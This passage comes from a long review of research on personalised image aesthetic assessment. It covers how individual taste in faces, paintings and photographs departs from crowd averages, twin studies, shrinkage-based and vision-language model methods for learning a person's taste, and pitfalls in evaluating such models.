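Some people in a crowd may have reversed taste even if the reversal model gives only a small gain. Suppose two of the eight numbers measure how abstract a painting is, and the crowd's weights on them have opposite signs. The reweighting model can then turn a preference for realistic paintings into a preference for abstract ones by strengthening one weight and weakening the other, without changing either sign. This happened for 16% of the LAPIS raters.

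Higashi therefore ran a second check without the networks. He estimated each rater's weights directly from that person's ratings, then measured how much the predictions worsened when he forced every weight to have the same sign as the crowd's. On LAPIS the correlation dropped by 0.046 on average, and by more than 0.02 for 53% of the raters. For the 102 faces the restriction improved predictions by 0.045, because it stabilized weights that otherwise depended on a few dozen ratings.

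One direction, from abstract to figurative, accounted for 64% of the variation in weights between LAPIS raters. Overall, the raters preferred figurative paintings, but 28% leaned toward abstract ones.

These raters are one end of a continuous range of taste, not a separate group of abstract-art lovers. The weights had a single peak, and the crowd's weight lay only 0.62 standard deviations above zero. A bell curve centred there puts 27% of people below zero, almost exactly the share that Higashi counted. He also simulated 500 raters with a continuous spread of weights, and their results resembled those from LAPIS. When one in ten simulated raters had a fully reversed taste for abstraction, the reversal model gained only 0.005.

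The average baseline still has some value for most of the 28%, because other qualities of a painting matter to them too. Only 9.6% of the LAPIS raters had weights that opposed the crowd's when all eight numbers were taken together, and for them the average tends to rank paintings backwards.

Photographs lie between faces and paintings, but reversal helped on one photograph dataset, EVA, and hardly at all on the other, AADB. The advantage on EVA remained when Higashi cut that dataset to 68 raters, the number he had used from AADB. The datasets also differ in their rating scales, kinds of photograph and number of ratings per photograph, and he couldn't tell which of these was responsible.

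In EVA, raters' weights varied along about four directions, and 29% of raters were on the opposite side of the main one from the majority. They tended to like still lifes and close-ups, and to dislike the landscapes and buildings that most people preferred. None opposed the crowd overall, because a reversal along one direction leaves the others unchanged.

Ratings of jokes suggest that weak agreement between people need not mean their preferences are reversed. Higashi used ratings from 11,067 people in Jester, a dataset of how funny people find jokes. The average baseline correlated at only 0.34 with a person's ratings, the lowest figure in any of the rating datasets, yet the reversal model improved on the reweighting model by just 0.004. The improvement should have been larger if people disagreed mainly by valuing opposite ends of the same qualities.

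The evidence on jokes is thin, though. Higashi estimated weights from a median of 70 jokes per person, and the weights from two halves of the same person's ratings agreed poorly. The eight numbers also miss much of what people find funny. A method that ignores the content of the jokes and uses other people's departures to predict one person's gained 0.10 with 50 jokes, almost twice as much as the reweighting model. Some people's tastes in humour may be reversed along qualities that the models never found.

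People can disagree widely about smells even when there is almost nothing to learn about their individual tastes. Fifty-five people rated the pleasantness of 480 odour molecules, and 68% of the variance remained after removing each person's offset and each smell's average. But these remainders correlated at only 0.31 across repeated ratings, and personalisation gave no detectable improvement.

### What the single-image model can't test

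Higashi trained the single-image model only on faces, so the results for paintings and photographs don't address single-image reactions. Even for faces, the test can detect only some of these reactions, because the model computes all of a person's adjustments from the same four numbers. It can learn a reaction to one face only if other people with similar numbers share it, so it would miss a reaction unique to one person, like the one to the grandmother's kitchen.

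Such reactions could explain some of the variation in LAPIS ratings. A LAPIS rater's first and second ratings of the same image correlate at 0.71, so a perfect model of the person would reach a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.71} = 0.84$. The reversal model reached 0.575, so its predictions correlate at roughly 0.68 with people's stable taste and explain a little under half of the variance in it. The rest could come from single-image reactions, qualities that eight numbers don't capture, or preferences that 100 ratings are too few to pin down. Separating these would require many more ratings from each person, including repeat ratings of the same pictures.

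### The same paintings with different raters

The strongest evidence for reversal comes from one group of raters. For the XPASS-Vis raters, who judged some of the same paintings, personalisation gained only 0.028, and allowing reversal added another 0.007. Only 3.1% of them had weights that, overall, opposed the crowd's.

Higashi then tested each model on the other dataset's raters. The model trained on LAPIS raters gained 0.043 on XPASS-Vis raters. The model trained on XPASS-Vis raters gained 0.085 on LAPIS raters, with only 50 ratings from each person. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on whose ratings the model predicts, and much less on whose ratings it learned from.

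The XPASS-Vis raters were more alike than the LAPIS raters, and only 7% of them preferred abstract art, compared with 17%. They were also less consistent, with a retest correlation of 0.59 against 0.71. This lowers the highest correlation a perfect model could reach by about a tenth, from 0.84 to 0.77, and makes each person's taste harder to learn from 100 ratings. The difference in consistency seems too small to explain why the gain was less than a third of the gain on LAPIS.

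Higashi warns that the LAPIS percentages aren't fixed values for people in general, or for these paintings. They also depend on the image network used. With two other networks, the share of raters on the opposite side was 24% and 30%.

Higashi reanalysed existing data and didn't preregister his hypotheses and methods. He formulated the four models after analysing the first dataset, and settled on his explanation of the LAPIS results after seeing them. He tested that explanation on artificial raters and a second group of real raters, but these tests can't replace a prediction made in advance. None of the datasets includes people who rated both faces and artworks, so part of the difference between the two could come from differences between the raters.

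### Does taste carry over from one kind of image to another?

If someone who likes spare, simple paintings also likes plain clothes, a model could use their taste in paintings to predict their taste in clothes. Hayashi and colleagues tested this with the XPASS-Vis ratings of art, fashion photographs and landscapes. They trained a personalised model on one kind of image, including 100 ratings from the person it had to predict, and tested how well it predicted that person's ranking of images of another kind. They also tried eight methods meant to compensate for the visual differences between the kinds of image, using images of the new kind but no ratings of them.

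| Model | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Personalised model, trained on another kind of image | 0.145 |
| The same, with the best of the eight methods | 0.280 |
| Generic model, trained on the kind of image in the test | 0.424 |
| Personalised model, trained on the kind of image in the test | 0.470 |

The best transfer method scored about 60% as high as direct training. Hayashi and colleagues considered this encouraging evidence that personal taste carries over from one kind of image to another to a meaningful extent. Transfer from art to landscapes worked best, at 0.361, and transfer from art to fashion was worst, at 0.219.

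The experiment doesn't establish that much, because the score of 0.280 reflects both private and shared taste. Sharp, well-composed or colourful pictures may appeal to most people in all three categories, and a model could learn this from art and apply it to landscapes without capturing anything about the individual. The score is also far below the generic model's 0.424. The experiment lacks a generic model trained on one kind of image and tested on another with the same eight methods. If that model scored as high as the personalised one, the transfer would come entirely from shared taste.

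Higashi's analysis of the same raters offers better evidence. He compared every pair of raters who had judged at least ten of the same images, and found that pairs who agreed about one kind of image also tended to agree about the others, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.46. Some of this may be because two people with ordinary tastes will agree about almost everything.

Raters whose preferences in art were the reverse of the crowd's were no more likely than other raters to show the same reversal on fashion or landscapes.

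### People with typical taste

Taste typicality is the correlation between a person's ratings and the group's average ratings. When it is high, a generic model can easily predict that person's ratings. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, had people rate pictures of ordinary things such as beaches, buildings and books, and everyday sounds such as doorbells and dripping water. They found a moderate correlation between how typical people's taste was in pictures and in sounds. In these data, typicality accounted for most of the differences between people that the researchers could explain.

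*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, reanalysed ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces by about 1,500 Australian twins and found the same tendency with exceptions. Raters with typical taste in scenes tended to have typical taste in faces, but typicality for abstract images was almost unrelated to typicality for faces. Unlike in the smaller study, raters differed most in their offset, and typicality came second. In XPASS-Vis, how closely a rater's weights matched the crowd's also carried over only weakly between kinds of image, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.29.

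Carelessness may explain some of the carry-over. A person who clicks at random appears to have atypical taste in everything. In XPASS-Vis, people's self-consistency also correlated across the three kinds of image, at 0.26 to 0.29. Bignardi and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5.

*Aesthetics*, a commentary by Pombo and Pelli (2022), suggests that because the typicality of a person's taste is similar across the senses, Spotify's music recommendations might help to predict Netflix's film recommendations. A service could use typicality to judge how far to trust the average when predicting a new user's taste, but typicality alone would be of limited help because two people with equally atypical taste may like completely different things.

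### Genes and upbringing

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the difference to genes.

Bignardi and colleagues correlated the ratings of the two people in each pair and averaged the results over the three kinds of image. The average was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Genes make a small difference. Identical twins who grew up together agree only slightly more than strangers do, so most of what makes a person's taste individual must come from something other than genes or the childhood home.

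Genes have more to do with how typical a person's taste is. They accounted for 36% of the differences in typicality for scenes and 33% for faces. For abstract images they accounted for none, and the environment that twins share accounted for 29%. The remainder, about two thirds for every kind of image, includes measurement error and everything that happens to only one twin.

Earlier twin studies of faces estimated the heritability of individual preferences, the share of the differences between people that is associated with their genes, at 22% and 30%. Bignardi and colleagues point out that those studies used a measure very close to typicality. Twins can be equally unusual in their tastes and still disagree about every face, so the figures mostly describe how far people's tastes differ from the average and give little information about which faces they like.

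Very few twin studies have been done on paintings. Two measured how closely people's judgements of paintings and drawings matched experts' opinions, and their estimates of the heritability of this agreement ranged from 0% to 67%. Each group of twins had only about 60 pairs, so neither figure is reliable.

### Experience and personal meaning

Starr (2023), in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, argues that people judge pictures on many qualities at once and that each person learns from experience how much each one counts. In one study Starr reviews, some people responded most strongly to art that filled them with awe, while others preferred art that frightened them. Starr also suggests that people disagree more about art than about faces partly because they build up knowledge of styles differently. On this account, much of private taste consists of personal weights that a model could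 learn.

Bignardi and colleagues list three experiences that go with liking a thing more: having seen it before, having good associations with it, and finding that it relates to oneself. For associations, Chen, Chang and colleagues give the example of a person who likes red towels more than blue ones because red ones were once cheaper.

A model can learn an association more easily if it affects ratings of many images. If the cheap towels left someone with a liking for red things, that person would also rate red cars and red dresses higher, and a few dozen ratings could reveal the liking as a weight on colour. Someone may also give a photograph of the street where they grew up a 5 every time. A retest would show that this reaction is real, but their ratings of other streets wouldn't predict it. A model would need to know where the person grew up.

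## Learning one person's taste from that person's ratings

A person's ratings can show a liking for red things or abstract paintings, but a model has to learn it from very few ratings. Researchers usually test personalised models with 10 or 100 ratings per person, since few users would rate more. ResNet-50, a standard image network that several research groups have personalised, has about 25 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

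Much simpler models have the same problem. Suppose a program describes each picture by 390 numbers and predicts its rating as a weighted sum of them. If a person has rated only ten pictures, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce those ratings exactly but give different predictions for other pictures. Choosing among them requires more information, which usually comes from other people's ratings.

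### How much weight a few ratings deserve

Suppose nobody tends to rate images higher or lower in general, but one person rates four photographs of harbours an average of one point higher than other people do. To predict that person's rating of a fifth harbour photograph, a program could add the full point to other people's average rating for it, which would rely entirely on four noisy ratings, or add nothing, which would ignore them. Shrinkage means adding part of the point, and a larger part when there are more ratings.

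The right part depends on two variances. Let people's liking for harbours vary around the average with a variance $\tau^2$ of 0.25. Let each single rating vary around the person's liking with a variance $\sigma^2$ of 1, because of noise and reactions to particular pictures. Write $t$ for how far the person's liking lies from the average, and $\bar d$ for the mean distance of their $n$ ratings from the average. If the program estimates $t$ as $w\bar d$, its expected squared error is

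$$\mathrm{E}\!\left[(w\bar d - t)^2\right] = (1-w)^2\tau^2 + w^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n} = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2} = \frac{n}{n+4}.$$

| Ratings of harbours | Weight on the person's ratings | Error if the program ignores them | Error if it trusts them completely | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
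| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |

With four ratings from a person, predicting from those ratings alone is exactly as inaccurate as predicting from the group average alone, and weighting the two equally halves the error. The group average counts for as much as four of the person's ratings.

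These are errors in estimating how much the person likes harbours in general. Ratings of individual harbour photographs vary around that liking with a variance of 1, so 20 ratings reduce the squared error in predicting the rating of a new photograph only from 1.25 to 1.04. A person who rates 40 photographs split evenly among ten subjects also provides only four ratings per subject.

Shrinkage works less well for people with unusual taste. About one person in forty likes harbours at least a full point more than the average person does. For someone exactly one point above average, the program will on average predict only half a point above average after four ratings. Researchers also have to estimate the two variances from other people's ratings, and those estimates may not suit someone who differs from those people in ways they don't differ from each other.

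### Adapting a generic model to one person

Ren and colleagues trained a generic network on FLICKR-AES and then fitted a correction for each person. They subtracted the network's prediction from each of the person's ratings and trained a small model, a support vector regression, to predict the difference. The model used the photograph's type of content and estimates of attributes such as lighting and colour harmony. For a new photograph, they added the predicted difference to the generic score. Unlike a rater offset, this correction varies from image to image, so it can change the order in which a program ranks a person's photographs.

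**Meta-learning.** Ren and colleagues' network learned only to predict averages. In meta-learning, a network also practises adapting to people. Yang and colleagues describe the idea as treating each person's ratings as a separate task. Training usually repeats four steps:

1. Pick a person from the training data and split that person's ratings in two.
2. Adjust a copy of the network slightly on the first part.
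3. Measure the copy's errors on the second part.
4. Change the original network so that a copy adjusted in the same way would make smaller errors.

The result is a starting point from which a few small adjustments can greatly improve predictions for a new person. Because the adjustments are small, that person's ratings can't move the network far from what it learned from other people, which has an effect similar to shrinkage.

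MIR and ICI combine a rater's profile with measurements of the picture, and allow the effect of one to depend on the other. For example, strong colours could raise the predicted rating for younger raters and lower it for older ones. MIR computes these interactions between pairs of attributes, and ICI uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected items.

Hayashi and colleagues tested both models on XPASS-Vis. They divided the 129 raters into five groups and treated each group in turn as new users. For each group, the training had three stages:

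1. NIMA learned the other raters' average scores, using a fixed image network.
2. MIR or ICI, built on top of NIMA, learned from the other raters' individual ratings. The inputs included 45 measurements of colour, symmetry, texture and similar properties, and a profile with age, gender, nationality, education, personality and interests.
3. The model trained further on 100 ratings from one new user.

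The researchers used about 50 more of the person's ratings to decide when to stop training and another 50 to test the model, so each new user actually contributed about 150 ratings to the model. The table gives the average Spearman correlation per person.

| Model | Art | Fashion | Landscape | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIMA (generic) | 0.468 | 0.337 | 0.467 | 0.424 |
| MIR | 0.527 | 0.361 | 0.483 | 0.457 |
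| ICI | 0.539 | 0.366 | 0.504 | 0.470 |
| Gain of ICI over NIMA | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.046 |

For art, ICI scored clearly above 0.49, the estimated ceiling for a model of shared taste, so it very likely learned some private taste. It scored only slightly above the ceiling of 0.48 for landscapes and below the ceiling of 0.44 for fashion, so those gains could come from predicting shared taste better. ICI also used the profiles and the picture measurements, so the comparison with NIMA doesn't show how much of the gain came from the person's own ratings.

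Hayashi and colleagues also report the concordance correlation, which drops when predictions are consistently too high or too low, or when they vary too much or too little. Its mean was 0.281 for NIMA and 0.423 for ICI, an increase of about 50%, while the rank correlation increased by about 10%. Much of what ICI learned was therefore how people use the rating scale.

**Task vectors.** Yun and Choo (2024), in *Scaling Up Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Task Vector Customization*, greatly reduced how much a model has to learn from each person. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on existing datasets of average scores. Subtracting the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones gives a task vector, which records how training on one dataset changed the network. A personal model is the original network plus a mixture of these changes:

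$$\theta_p = \theta_0 + \sum_k \lambda_{pk}\,\tau_k,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original network, $\tau_k$ is the task vector for dataset $k$, and $\lambda_{pk}$ says how much of it to add for person $p$. The person's ratings determine only the coefficients $\lambda_{pk}$, and learning these raised the scores for the 37 FLICKR-AES test users. The drawback is that a mixture of datasets may not be able to express what is distinctive about someone's taste.

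### A linear readout from a vision-language model

Ryu and Yanaka's linear formula needs no training on other people's ratings. Its inputs are the numbers in the 15th layer of the model's language part, averaged over the words of the input, when the model receives a picture with the instruction "Assess the aesthetics of this image." Ridge regression gives each number a weight, choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

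$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Here $y$ contains the person's ratings and $X$ the numbers for each picture. The second term penalises large weights, and tests within the training ratings set its strength, $\alpha$. The penalty is another form of shrinkage, but it pulls the weights towards zero. If all the weights were zero, the formula would predict the person's own mean rating for every picture, not other people's opinion of it.

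The table compares the formula with other ways of using the same model, for 200 people per dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's existing parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

| Qwen3-VL 4B, Spearman correlation per person | PARA, 10 ratings | PARA, 100 ratings | LAPIS, 10 ratings | LAPIS, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a score, without any ratings | 0.570 | 0.570 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
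| Showing it pictures the person rated | 0.197 | – | 0.221 | – |
| LoRA on the person's ratings | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
| Linear formula, fitted to average ratings | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.338 | 0.420 |
| Linear formula, fitted to the person's ratings | 0.401 | 0.611 | 0.390 | 0.568 |
| The same, using only 11 attributes | 0.466 | 0.597 | 0.264 | 0.468 |

With ten photographs from PARA, the formula did much worse than asking the model for a score. It did better when the ten targets were average ratings instead of the person's own, because averages are less noisy. On paintings, ten of the person's own ratings worked better than ten averages, because people differ more about paintings and averages miss more of each person's taste.

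Ryu and Yanaka also reduced each picture to 11 attributes, such as colour harmony and depth of field, before fitting. For photographs, this improved predictions with ten ratings, since the formula had fewer weights to estimate, and did little harm with 100. For paintings, it made predictions worse with either number of ratings, so the 11 attributes must miss much of what people respond to in art.

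Showing the model a person's ratings as examples worked worst on photographs. For 153 of the 200 PARA raters, the model then gave every test photograph the same score, so the correlation was undefined and Ryu and Yanaka left those people out of the average. LoRA helped little on photographs and failed on paintings. Ryu and Yanaka suggest that LoRA's training objective treats a score as text, which makes it hard for the model to learn fine differences between scores from so few examples.

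The formula also doesn't depend on one dataset of averages. ICI, trained on other raters' ratings of PARA photographs, scored 0.620 on PARA with 100 ratings per person, while the formula scored 0.611. With 100 ratings per person of LAPIS paintings, the same ICI model scored only 0.206, while the formula scored 0.568. But the formula didn't carry over well between figurative and abstract paintings. When Ryu and Yanaka fitted it to a person's ratings of one kind and tested it on the other, it did only slightly better than the methods that use the model's written answers.

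### Learning in advance how people differ

Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, kept the linear formula but changed what it shrinks towards. They asked six vision-language models to rate each picture and recorded the probability each model gave to every score, along with its internal numbers. Adding the outputs of three image networks gave 390 numbers per picture. They then fitted separate weights for every rater outside the test group, 219 people for PARA and 367 for LAPIS. The mean of those weights, $\mu$, is a generic model. Their covariance gives $\Sigma$, which describes how much people's weights differ and which weights tend to differ together. The estimate for a new person is

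$$\hat w = \left(\Sigma^{-1} + \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}\left(\Sigma^{-1}\mu + \frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The harbour example is the simplest case of this formula. With a single weight, $\Sigma = 0.25$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and four ratings of harbours, the estimate is $(4\mu + 4\bar y)/8$, halfway between the crowd's value $\mu$ and the person's mean rating $\bar y$.

When a model has many weights, the amount of shrinkage differs by direction. People differ a lot in how much they like abstract art, so a few ratings are enough to move a new person's estimate along that direction. Along directions where the other raters nearly all agree, the same few ratings barely change the estimate. This fits Higashi's finding that 10 to 20 judgements are enough to estimate a new person's taste once a model has learned how people differ.

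| Spearman correlation per person | PARA, no ratings | PARA, 10 | PARA, 100 | LAPIS, no ratings | LAPIS, 10 | LAPIS, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's ratings only | – | 0.325 | 0.606 | – | 0.265 | 0.554 |
| Undertone | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.421 | 0.532 | 0.627 |

On PARA, the generic model reached nearly all of the final correlation without any of the person's ratings. Ten ratings from the person raised the correlation by 0.008, and 100 raised it by about 0.037. The gain from 100 ratings was larger for the 50 PARA raters who agreed least with the crowd (0.067) and for LAPIS paintings (0.206). The gain on PARA is small but does depend on whose ratings the model gets. Replacing the person's 100 ratings with 100 from a random other rater lowered the correlation by 0.051.

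Additional ratings eventually improve predictions only slightly. For the 140 PARA raters with at least 1,000 ratings, the correlation rose by 0.017 between 100 and 500 ratings and by 0.006 between 500 and 1,000. At 1,000 ratings, the correlation for the version without other people's ratings was only 0.008 lower.

Jadhav and colleagues found that, with 100 ratings, shrinking equally in every direction instead of using the full pattern of differences lowered the correlation by 0.021. A prior learned from PARA photographs worked to some extent on paintings, reaching a correlation of 0.573 with 100 ratings, but this was 0.054 lower than with a prior learned from LAPIS raters. They acknowledge that their method pulls predictions towards majority taste and works least well for people unlike any earlier rater.

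### Choosing the images and borrowing from similar people

Ten ratings tell a model more if the person rates the right pictures. If everyone likes a sunset, a high rating for it says little about the person. Ren and colleagues had already proposed an active learning algorithm, which chooses the images a person should rate next. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*, combined a newer way of choosing images with models of similar people. Their system, PRAC, works as follows:

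1. A vision-language model learns to predict what share of people will rate each picture excellent, good, fair, bad or poor.
2. For every candidate picture, the system measures how widely the predicted ratings spread and how much the prediction changes when the prompt includes the person's profile. It picks the pictures with the highest combined score, with weights of 0.7 for the spread and 0.3 for the change.
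3. The system trains a small LoRA addition on the person's ratings of those pictures.
4. It compares the effect of this training with the effect for earlier users, and selects six who resemble the person without resembling each other too much.
5. It blends the six users' LoRA additions, giving the most similar users the most weight.

According to the formula for the last step, the final model contains only other people's additions. The person's ratings determine whose additions to use and in what proportions.

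| Version of PRAC, Spearman correlation | PARA, 10 ratings | PARA, 100 ratings | FLICKR-AES, 10 ratings | FLICKR-AES, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, no blending | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.672 |
| Chosen pictures, no blending | 0.640 | 0.701 | 0.661 | 0.717 |
| Chosen pictures and blending | 0.707 | 0.733 | 0.692 | 0.778 |

With ten ratings, blending helped much more than choosing the pictures better. On PARA, blending added 0.067 and the better choice of pictures added 0.006. Ten ratings are probably too few to train even a small addition to the model, but they may be enough to find people with similar taste.

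The gains from choosing training pictures depend on how the researchers set up the test. If a system trains on the pictures that divide people most, the pictures left for testing could be the uncontroversial ones, which are easier to predict. To avoid this, researchers have to set the test pictures aside before the selection, but the paper's account of the selection doesn't include this step. In FLICKR-AES, some test users also have as few as five photographs left after 100 training ratings, and a rank correlation on so few is mostly luck.

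Yang, Gu and colleagues also compiled published results for earlier methods:

| Method, Spearman correlation | FLICKR-AES, 10 ratings | FLICKR-AES, 100 ratings | PARA, 10 ratings | PARA, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted correction (Ren and colleagues) | 0.513 | 0.524 | – | – |
| Meta-learning (BLG-PIAA) | 0.561 | 0.669 | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Interactions (MIR) | – | – | 0.702 | 0.716 |
| Task vectors (Yun and Choo) | 0.668 | 0.748 | – | – |
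| PRAC | 0.692 | 0.778 | 0.707 | 0.733 |

Later methods also start from better image networks, so the rapid gains may not come entirely from better modelling of individuals. Jadhav and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.681 on PARA without any of the person's ratings. Ten ratings raised the score by 0.0003, and 100 raised it by 0.014. The best score in the table for 100 ratings on PARA is therefore only 0.052 above that of a generic model from 2022.

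Networks trained on PARA still beat Undertone under PARA's original test procedure, where Undertone scored 0.659 with 10 ratings and 0.678 with 100. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to the networks' better generic model. The person's ratings raised Undertone's score by 0.007 with 10 ratings and 0.029 with 100, which was more than they raised the ResNet-50's.

### Two traps in testing

**Pooled correlations.** A pooled correlation can rise substantially when a model learns who rates generously. If the equal-variance crowd has a rater offset with a variance of 0.5, a perfect model of shared taste has a pooled correlation of $\sqrt{1/3.5} = 0.53$ with individual ratings. Learning every person's offset as well raises the correlation to $\sqrt{1.5/3.5} = 0.65$. This gain of 0.12 is larger than most of the gains from personalisation on photographs, yet the model still ranks each person's pictures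 in the same order. Its correlation computed separately for each person is 0.58 with or without the offsets.

Ryu and Yanaka made the same adjustment to a real model. They took the scores that Qwen3-VL 4B stated in words for PARA photographs and subtracted its average error on 100 of the person's ratings. $R^2$ improved from −1.277 to −0.672, while the Spearman correlation stayed at 0.570. A negative $R^2$ means that the predictions were less accurate than predicting the person's mean rating for every photograph. Correcting an offset is much easier than learning a preference, but offsets matter to an application that shows users a predicted score. Abe and colleagues reported absolute errors partly because a rank correlation ignores offsets.

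**The same images in training and testing.** A personalised model usually contains a generic model trained on many people's ratings. If that training included the test photographs, the generic model may have memorised their average ratings. On PARA, a network that had memorised the other raters' averages could reach a correlation of about 0.7 with a typical person's ratings, even if it could not predict ratings for new photographs.

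This may be acceptable for a museum's app, where earlier visitors have already rated the paintings a new visitor will see, but it is misleading for a private album, which nobody else has rated.

The XPASS-Vis scores probably benefited from such an overlap. Hayashi and colleagues say they kept the test users out of the earlier training stages, but they don't say the same of the pictures those users rated. About 13 people rated each picture, so for each picture a test user rated, roughly ten of the other raters were in the training group. The generic model trained on nine tenths of the pictures. Its image network stayed fixed, which makes memorising pictures harder but not impossible. Since the personalised models build on the generic one, the overlap probably raised all the scores more than it changed the gaps between them.

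Ryu and Yanaka avoided the problem by retraining ICI on 238 people and 12,204 photographs from PARA, none of which appeared in the test. Given 100 ratings per person, the retrained model reached a correlation of 0.620, compared with the 0.739 its developers had reported. The overlap in the developers' test could explain some of the difference, but the retrained model also had fewer photographs to learn from, and the test raters were different.

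Jadhav and colleagues split the photographs into five groups and predicted the ratings in each group using weights learned only from the other four. Even so, a large pretrained model's training data may have included the test photographs and their scores. One of their six vision-language models, Idefics3-8B, predicted average scores better on PARA's training photographs than on its test photographs, by 0.039, which suggests that it had been trained on PARA's training data. For the other five models, the difference was at most 0.012.

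### Does fitting help everyone?

A method's average score can hide large differences between people. Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, asked 165 people in the United States to compare pairs of AADB photographs. For each pair, people chose the photograph they enjoyed more, or said they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither or found the two too different to compare. Everyone judged the same 20 pairs, then each person judged 80 pairs that no one else saw.

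Goree and colleagues then ran Ren and colleagues' model on the 80 pairs. The generic version predicted 42.6% of the answers correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three possible outcomes. Fitting the model to each person's 20 shared pairs hardly changed the average accuracy, but it doubled the standard deviation between people, from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points. The predictions improved for some people and got worse for others.

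We would expect this result from fitting a flexible model to 20 answers with too little shrinkage. Ren and colleagues had added a correction to a generic score, but Goree and colleagues had to adapt the method to a new kind of answer, so they used a classifier to predict each choice. A method that falls back on the generic prediction when it has little evidence would probably have made predictions worse for fewer people. On XPASS-Vis, with 100 ratings and a model that started from other people's ratings, the spread between people didn't grow. For art it fell from 0.20 for NIMA to 0.15 for ICI, and for fashion and landscapes it hardly changed.

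Goree and colleagues also draw on feminist philosophers who argue that supposedly universal standards of beauty reflect the people who set them. They argue that a dataset's average ratings likewise reflect the people who rated the pictures, whose taste some users will share more than others. As evidence, they report that the published AADB scores predicted between 29% and 58% of each participant's answers, and did worse than random guessing for 12 participants.

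Much of that range is chance. With only 80 pairs per person, accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points even if everyone's answers were equally predictable, and about seven of the 165 people would fall below random guessing. Goree and colleagues observed a standard deviation close to that, 6.5 points, for the generic model. The doubled spread after fitting is too large to explain by chance.

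Goree and colleagues also used their participants' answers to score each photograph, and these scores correlated at only 0.27 with the photographs' AADB scores. The correlation is low partly because the new scores are noisy, since each photograph appeared in fewer than four comparisons on average, and partly because the question changed from how aesthetic a photograph is to which one people enjoy more. The researchers then tried to predict where a participant would disagree with the AADB scores, using demographic details, aesthetic attributes and the content of the photographs. Together these explained 2.3% of the variation.

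They conclude that researchers should stop evaluating personalised models on benchmark datasets and instead study the specific groups of people who will use them. Benchmarks are still useful for comparing two methods on the same people and pictures, as when Undertone showed the value of learning how other raters differ. But a gain measured on one group doesn't reliably predict the gain for another, because people in some groups differ more in taste than people in others, as Higashi found when two groups rated the same paintings.

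In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, a later study, Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025) found that the app and the models behind it succeed only if people can make sense of them, which a correlation with ratings doesn't measure. They recommend involving users before researchers decide what the model should predict.

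## Predicting taste from a description of the person

A model can't learn a new user's taste from ratings until that user has rated some pictures. But an app often has other information about the user, such as age, country or interest in art. If this information predicted taste, the app could personalise its choices from the first day.

Language models have made the idea more attractive, because a program can write the profile in words and tell the model to answer as that person. Argyle and colleagues (2023) found that a language model given people's demographic details could reproduce the spread of opinion survey answers in many groups. Later researchers found that simulated answers vary less than real ones and misrepresent some groups' opinions.

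### What a profile reveals about a new rater

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad first tested profiles without a language model. They subtracted each image's average rating from its individual ratings in PARA, EVA and LAPIS. The difference is the rater's departure from the crowd, which combines rater offset, private taste and noise. They then tested whether linear regression could use the profiles of new raters to predict their departures. The profiles included age, gender, education and experience with art or photography. For comparison, they used each person's average departure on half of the images to predict that person's departures on the other half.

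The table gives the share of the variance in departures that each method explained.

| Dataset | Full profile | Best single item in the profile | The person's own ratings of other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | −1.5% | 0.4% (age) | 18% |
| EVA | −3.4% | none | 31% |
| LAPIS | −0.9% | 1.8% (interest in art) | 19% |

A negative share means that the regression did worse than predicting the same departure for everyone. This can happen when a regression learns the quirks of particular people. LAPIS has one Tunisian rater and one Turkish rater, for example, so a coefficient for either country would describe one person's habits. But ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients, did no better, so the profiles probably contained very little to learn. Even the figures for single items are a little too high, because the researchers chose the best item using the same raters they scored it on.

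Even one rating from the new user would be more useful than the best item in the profile. Suppose 19% of the variance in the departures on LAPIS comes from differences between people's average departures. By the shrinkage formula from the harbour example, one rating of a painting whose average the app already knows would explain about 3.6% of the variance, twice as much as interest in art. Five ratings would explain about 10%.

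All these predictions give a person the same number for every image, so they mostly concern the rater offset. The test shows that profiles are bad at predicting how generous a new rater will be, but it doesn't show whether they can predict which kinds of picture the person will prefer.

A description of the person can probably help predict taste for some pictures. In Brielmann and Pelli's study, men and women disagreed mainly about photographs of nude couples. A regression that adjusts all women's ratings by the same amount for every image would miss this pattern.

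### Telling a language model to play the rater

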